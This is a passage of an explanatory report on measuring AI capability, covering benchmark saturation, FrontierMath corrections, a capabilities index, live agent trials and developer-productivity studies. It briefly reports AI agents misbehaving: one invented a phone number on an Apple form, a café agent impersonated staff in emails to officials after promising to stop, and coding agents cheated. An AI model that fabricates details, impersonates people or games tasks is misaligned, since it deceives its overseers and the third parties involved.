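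| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The GPQA scores differ by at most 3.4 points, or about seven questions, while the Terminal-Bench scores differ by almost 39 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second on GPQA and last on Terminal-Bench. It may be as good at science questions as the other models, but if it were worse, GPQA could no longer show the difference.

The S-shaped curve from item response theory shows how quickly a test stops being informative. If a model has a probability *P* of answering a question correctly, the information the question gives about its ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This product is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time. A tester with only such easy questions would need about 13 times as many for an equally precise estimate.

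### FrontierMath Tier 4

The original Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says can take experts weeks to solve. When the set came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, but on a corrected version of the set.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
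| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The GPT-5.2 Pro score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

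Even the scores on the original version aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Grok 4 ran into connection errors on eight of 48 problems, which generally counted as failures. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were running out. It also tested some models by hand through their ordinary websites.

FrontierMath also contained errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and that another problem was misstated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review in May had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people had checked the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving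 43, two of them public.

The corrections alone could have raised scores a great deal. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 problems out of 48, and only about 30 of the 48 were sound. If all 18 were among the sound ones, the model had solved about 60% of those, and it might have scored 60% on a fully corrected set without any improvement in its maths. This is an upper estimate, since some errors don't stop a model from getting the mark. Even so, readers shouldn't attribute the whole rise from 38% to 75% between two OpenAI models to better training.

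The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of the models' limits. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, found that models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Running GPT-5 on the set 32 times added only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that more attempts would achieve little. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so some of the problems that seemed beyond the models may have had wrong answers in the key.

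The corrected set still shows rapid progress. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), while Fable 5 solved 36. Astra solved the last one days later. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If each benchmark lasts only a year or two, none can show progress over a decade. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, a method that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the curve from item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, so each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The paper finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

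The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2 units higher. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test is 2 units more difficult than the easy one. If the latest model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, it is 1 unit above that test's difficulty and 3 units above the old model.

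By this method, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimated capabilities closely follow METR's time horizons and predict them better than GPQA scores do. Progress seemed to speed up from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 around April 2024. But when Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

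A single number fits so well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham looked for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. He offers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or they may have many unrelated abilities that improve together because customers want all of them and companies pay for training data in each.

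The scores look much the same whether models have one general ability or several separate ones. A second, weaker pattern slightly supports the idea of separate abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did well at tasks that involve using a computer but relatively badly at vision and advanced maths, which matches what Anthropic was thought to be focusing on. If one ability determined all the scores, that focus should have improved their maths too. Other researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single factor behind models' scores and another that found three.

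Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general pattern. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Whether abilities are separate matters for forecasts, because if they are, companies will have to pay for each improvement, and progress will depend on continued spending.

Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of training for any one of them. If system B's 18 extra points of test-specific skill occurred on only one test, they would raise a simple average of 40 tests by less than half a point. If its developers had prepared equally for all 40, they would have inflated the average by the full 18 points. The index also retains other faults its benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say the collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning, lacks realism, and includes some tests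 with high error rates.

A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version that used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable led Astra 167 to 164.

The index still needs hard tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.7 units, more than a year of progress at the average rate. If the only evidence were a saturated test of 100 questions, one faulty question could change a model's estimated capability by that much.

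### Are benchmarks finished?

Many people in AI think that benchmarks are becoming a bad investment. A hard one can cost millions of dollars and take six months to build, and models can saturate it within a year or two, or even before it comes out. Its replacement has to be harder, so it costs more. Kapoor and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks have needed successors in the past two years, and that models are already approaching the top scores on those too. Researchers keep moving to new benchmarks without knowing whether models' underlying capabilities are improving as much as their scores.

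Burnham thinks this is an overreaction to a recent jump in ability. He points to two earlier jumps, when models mastered simple questions and language exercises around the time of GPT-4, and later when the first reasoning models mastered some of the maths tests. Each time, designers found harder tasks. He also argues that a saturated benchmark is still useful. Even if a model scores 100% on the day a benchmark comes out, people learn that AI can do those tasks, when before they had only a vague impression that it was improving.

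He gives the example of Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader needs some knowledge of the world to see that "it" is the trophy. People once listed success on such tests among the signs that general AI had arrived. Models reached the top scores and the world didn't change overnight, but Burnham thinks the result correctly showed that computers could now handle ordinary language. Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much impact if it had stopped improving there.

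Burnham is right that a saturated test can settle whether AI can do a certain kind of task. But it can't show which model is best or how fast models are improving, which is often what governments and investors want to know.

Adamczewski expects good benchmarks to become both more expensive and more valuable. A team with the only unsaturated test would have something very valuable. He guesses that AI makes him about twice as fast at building benchmarks, though he knows that people estimate this badly. Burnham recommends releasing a few hard sample tasks first, so that designers find out early whether models can already do them.

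In Epoch AI's newsletter, Burnham suggests making harder tests by giving up one of the usual features of a benchmark. The IKEA puzzle, for example, gave up the text-only format. To make tasks longer, designers could have a model play a complex card game many times in a row. Where grading is hard, they could use institutions in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Burnham suggests trying the same with short-story competitions and law reviews.

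Designers can also stop requiring that human experts do better than AI, and set tasks that no human has managed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) around the time it was saturating Tier 4.

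Software can grade these proofs, so companies can train models to write them. Such training is less of a problem here than with GPQA, because mathematicians want the proofs however a model learned to find them, while GPQA questions already have answers.

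## Testing systems in live settings

A company can train a model on thousands of tasks that a program can grade, but it is harder to give the model practice at publishing an app in Apple's App Store, which involves security certificates, compliance forms and a reviewer who may take days to answer. Some researchers therefore give an AI system one long, real task and closely study what it does. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation and distinguish it from a benchmark on five dimensions.

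| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Closed test environment | Real users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large collection | One or a few |
| Human intervention | None after set-up | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing |
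| Method of judging | One overall score | Close reading of the logs, the record of everything the system did |

No single dimension decides whether something counts as an open-world evaluation. Anthropic's livestream of a Claude model playing Pokémon Red counts, even though a video game is a closed environment, because it was one long task that people followed in detail. Anthropic also used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, which was real work in a real setting, but its main purpose was to fix Firefox rather than to find out what the agents could do.

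### An app in the App Store

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it. They already knew that AI could write code, but they wanted to see whether it could handle the slow, bureaucratic steps that follow.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. They told the agent that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. Setup took about eight hours of their time and $50, and they did two practice runs that ended before submitting anything to Apple.

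In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them to deal with a crash of the harness or with steps that Apple or the researchers reserved for a person, such as approving a two-factor login. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had already received the login details it couldn't find. After a prompt from the team, it found a stored key that let it continue.

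According to the logs, when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. The researchers suspect that their warning about requests for help may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app despite the made-up number, a sound switch that does nothing, and a badly formatted screenshot, so its approval is weak evidence of quality.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

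The experiment shows that an agent can publish an app with very little help. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they told the public, because a spammer would need to do the set-up only once and could then submit apps in bulk. But one run can't show how often an agent would succeed. By the usual 5% standard in statistics, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Apple raised no objections, so the researchers couldn't see how the agent would respond to a rejection.

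An ordinary benchmark might have recorded this run as a failure, because nobody would have been there to approve the login. A system can also score low on a benchmark because it met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software) or exceeded a website's limit on requests. In a single run, a person can remove the obstacle and see whether the system can do the rest.

A tester can also spend far more on a single task. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The finished compiler could compile the Linux kernel. A benchmark of 200 such tasks would cost $4 million per model, so benchmark designers set smaller budgets and may never see what a system can do with a large one. Kapoor and colleagues consider finding a system's best performance the main use of open-world evaluations.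 This matters for early warning because a task that costs $20,000 today may soon be cheap.

Readers also disagreed about Carlini's result. Enthusiasts saw it as months of expert work done in two weeks, while critics pointed out that the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state in advance what a success would show, which might have prevented some of this disagreement.

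### Shops and cafés run by agents

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

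Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. By then the shop had newer Claude models, but Anthropic had also changed the instructions and tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Many customers had also tired of pressing for discounts. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the models alone.

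The agents still needed people to catch their mistakes. They were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper agent also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded it to give away merchandise.

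Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with human baristas and a manager called Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini. In August, Epoch AI named it as a favourite test of whether AI can do whole jobs. Mona arranged electricity and internet access, obtained permits and hired staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports an order for 3,000 rubber gloves and cites Andon Labs' explanation that the agent forgets earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can process at once.

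Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reported that by May the café had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* put sales for the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about 3,100 a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days had fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten purchases would have to average over 300 kronor each to match the early daily average. Publicity probably accounted for much of the first weeks' sales, since many early customers enjoyed the novelty of an AI-run café.

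### Profit as a test score

Profit is an appealing score because it is a real outcome. It depends on every part of running a business, including parts a test designer would have left out, and an agent can't raise it by writing what a grader likes to read.

*A Simple Evaluation for Transformative AI* (2025) proposes a minimal live test in which an AI system gets internet access, a bitcoin address and an instruction to increase the balance within 24 hours. The paper adapts the idea from AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test". A pass is meant to signal transformative AI, meaning AI that irreversibly changes the whole of society. The test costs almost nothing to set up, and anyone can check the result. Its main drawback, according to the paper, is that an AI able to pass would probably already be disrupting the world, so the test would give little warning.

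The test could also be much easier than that. Any increase counts, so a single donation from an amused reader would be enough. A phishing scam would count as well. One suggested variation gives the AI some bitcoin to start with, and then it could pass by gambling. Suppose it has 1,023 small units of bitcoin and bets on fair coin flips. It stakes one unit, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at its first win, when it is one unit ahead. It fails only if it loses ten times in a row:

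$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

This takes no skill, and the average gain is zero because the rare failure loses all the money. If the test instead required the AI to double its money, a gambler would still pass half the time.

Luck also affects a shop's profits. Two agents might run identical shops, with one earning $50 a week more than the other on average. If each shop's weekly profit has a standard deviation of $200, the average difference would take 128 weeks to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, and both models would be obsolete by then.

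Profit also depends on the law. Many Swedish businesses require BankID, a digital identity system that the café's agent couldn't use. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that the agent therefore chose suppliers that didn't ask for it, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. Even a very good human manager might have struggled without BankID. The agent also wrote to government offices in the name of an Andon Labs employee, promised to stop, and then used another colleague's name. A test based only on profit would have rewarded this impersonation if it had got the café a permit sooner.

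Starting capital determines how many mistakes a business can survive, and competitors limit what it can earn. If ten cafés on one street had equally good managers, they might all barely break even. Their profits would then show how each manager compared with its rivals, but very little about how capable it was.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim could be tested by comparing similar cafés with equal budgets, some run by people and some by agents. Profit would be the right measure for a café owner choosing between the two, but a researcher who wants to know what the agents can do would learn more from the permits, the eggs and the emails.

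### Borrowing human judges

Testers can also rely on experts who already judge human work, as they did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad markers had refined their criteria over decades, and testers could readily compare the AI systems' marks with the contestants'. Epoch AI remarks that the marking of the AI solutions went so smoothly that few people commented on how unusual this was for a benchmark.

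With unsolved maths problems, people exercise much of their judgement before the test, when they choose which problems are worth solving. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI chooses problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring a new idea, and treats each as a case study. As with the Erdős problems, a program can confirm that a solution works, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the idea behind it is new. In August 2026, Epoch AI had the impression that mathematicians regarded AI's insights so far as the kind that people regularly have.

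Peer review at academic conferences is a less dependable test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI can also produce papers cheaply. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it doesn't have to disclose the other submissions.

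Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a good paper that was not yet public, then had some of the paper's authors grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on controlling a language model's personality by changing its internal weights, and the other on detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors for experiments.

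The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their scientific judgement was much worse. In the personality project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the tables project, the agent tried a few ideas that didn't work and wrote a paper arguing that no idea of that kind could work.

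The agents also made poor use of good advice. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. These reviews don't prove that AI can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

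The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and the AI reviewers made similar criticisms. More seriously, no human researcher attempted the same questions in the same six days. The agents failed to write a publishable paper, but most people might also fail to write one in a week.

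To check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes, the researchers gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. It made many of the same mistakes, though it managed its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The App Store result also makes the harness a less likely explanation, since an older Claude model had succeeded with OpenClaw. The difference in results may instead come from the tasks, because publishing an app has a definite end, while a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Two papers are too few to establish this, and newer models may do better.

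### Comparing and repeating live tests

Live tests are poor at ranking systems. Suppose one agent can publish an app 80% of the time and another 50%. If each tries once, the better agent wins 40% of the time, the worse one 10%, and they tie the other 50%. More attempts would help, but 100 runs at $1,000 each would cost $100,000 and put 100 unwanted apps in Apple's review queue.

Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, either. Apple may change its rules, and a later agent could find reports of the first experiment online, including the logs that Kapoor and colleagues released. An agent that publishes an app more easily in 2027 might be more capable or just better informed. Conditions also changed at the office shop, where customers lost interest in haggling.

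Live tests can also leave it unclear how much credit the AI deserves. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. But Next.js already had extensive tests for checking whether the new version worked, and an existing program, Vite, provided much of the functionality. In another experiment, researchers asked two coding agents to train a small model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

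Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and publishing the logs, so that outsiders can judge how much the system did. But the logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and even careful readers and the AI tools that help them may miss something important. The team watched its own agent daily and still didn't notice the invented phone number until a later review.

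## Comparing scores with productivity, adoption and revenue

One way to find out what a benchmark score means is to see what happens after scores rise. If programmers then finish their work sooner, or firms release more software, the benchmark may have predicted something useful. But measuring those outcomes has been about as hard as building the benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record their work in detail.

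### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

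Many earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one change into several. In this trial the programmers described each task before the coin flip, so the researchers could simply compare times:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

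After adjusting for task difficulty, they found that *S* was 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%, which would have meant 48 minutes for the same task. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

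The slowdown doesn't directly measure what AI could do. The programmers were free not to use it, so permission to use it could hardly have slowed them down if they had known when it would help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could add little. The AI performed badly on large, complex projects, lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

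Benchmark scores from the same period could be accurate and still fail to predict this result. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests, or broke the formatting rules. Such work may pass automatic checks, but METR's later study with maintainers showed how often they would reject it. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time.

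### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, for $50 an hour. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
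| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and that the true savings were larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other programmers refused to take part.

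Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. If the programmer submits all ten, the average saving is 26%. If the programmer holds back the three that AI speeds up most, the average is 5%. The coin flip is still fair and the 5% result is right for the seven submitted tasks, but it badly understates how much AI helps across all ten.

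Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the tasks they do finish will make working without AI look faster than it is. Programmers who used several agents had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR's lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, though METR believes most of the reluctance came from higher expectations of AI.

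METR therefore decided to change the design. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, so that more people would agree to work without AI. It could also have each programmer use AI for every task or for none. Nobody could then hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. A third option is to give everyone the same tasks. That would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the AI, but METR would then have the same difficulty as benchmark designers in choosing realistic ones. Any such trial will become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

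### Transcripts and surveys

METR has also tried cheaper methods. For one analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had actually spent. The results suggested that the staff had worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. This method tends to overstate the speedup because the transcripts cover only tasks that staff chose to give to AI. The second trial tended to understate it because it lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

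Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected a difference, because AI encourages people to do things that wouldn't otherwise be worth their time. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of 20. The researcher has worked 20 times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of their usual work, AI hasn't made that hour more valuable.

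There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged AI in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

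### From code to released software

A company's own records can cover all its programmers, including those who would never join a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that within a year, engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

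Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But other things also changed over that period, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

The estimated effect depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues estimated an average increase of 42% after people started using AI with their baseline method. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with coworkers who hadn't yet started, gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard their figures as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, because the company paid for unlimited AI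 use and strongly encouraged it.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose when individuals started using AI rather than when management announced pull requests as the target. This is good evidence that people weren't deliberately splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. He and colleagues say they couldn't measure whether the extra code was worth having.

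Reviewers couldn't keep up because the company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that programmers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But code that is merely hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble, and the company's count of merged pull requests wouldn't show it.

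The company's results also help explain the result of METR's first trial, which tested people on large, mature projects. At the company, output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 once people used AI. In older projects it rose by 12%, which was not statistically significant. The gains at the company also grew with experience, from about 12% at first to roughly double after nine months, so a short trial could miss most of that growth.

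In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to the release of finished software. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. They looked separately at tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together.

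| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the two figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

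Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code, test it and decide when a product is ready. AI may also inflate the figures at the top. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more code for each hour of expected work when they could use AI, although they took longer to finish. Both explanations are probably partly right. A manager who speeds up reviews would get more software released if reviewing is the bottleneck, but would achieve little if much of the extra code is padding.

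Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on two of them and hardly at all on one. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that firms write for themselves.

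### A bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes ten hours, eight writing code and two deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes two hours. A programmer can finish five projects in the time one used to take, and no further improvement in coding can raise that number.

Barak gives a formula for this, simplified from the work of an economist. If ρ is the share of the time that goes on work AI can't do, and AI does the rest λ times as fast, then

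$$\text{productivity gain} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/\lambda}$$

| Share of the work AI can do | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The formula shows how a benchmark score could rise a great deal with little effect on output. If AI already does 80% of a job ten times as fast as a person, making it instantaneous would only raise the gain from 3.6 to 5. Extending AI to half of the remaining work makes a bigger difference the faster AI is, and doubles the gain if AI is instantaneous. A coding benchmark measures progress on the part of the job that AI can already do, so it may not show whether the remaining work is shrinking. Checking the AI's code can also add to the remaining work. If it adds an hour to a ten-hour project, the gain from instantaneous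 AI falls from 5 to 3.3.

The formula assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, people can partly replace one with the other, for instance by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa (2026) uses a more flexible model to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and needed fixed proportions, the most they could usefully do is double both kinds of work, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much code. Kwa therefore assumes that extra code keeps adding value, but less and less of it:

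$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

*U* is the factor by which a researcher's total output increases, *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increases, and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. The result assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. METR's first trial suggests, very roughly, that AI may use 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose. If so, eight times as much code would be only 4.4 times as useful, and *U* would be about 2.1.

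AI research also depends on computing power, so progress speeds up less than researchers' output does. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, 2.8 times the output would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Eight times as much code could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa stresses that these are personal conclusions and that others at METR disagree.

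### Adoption and spending

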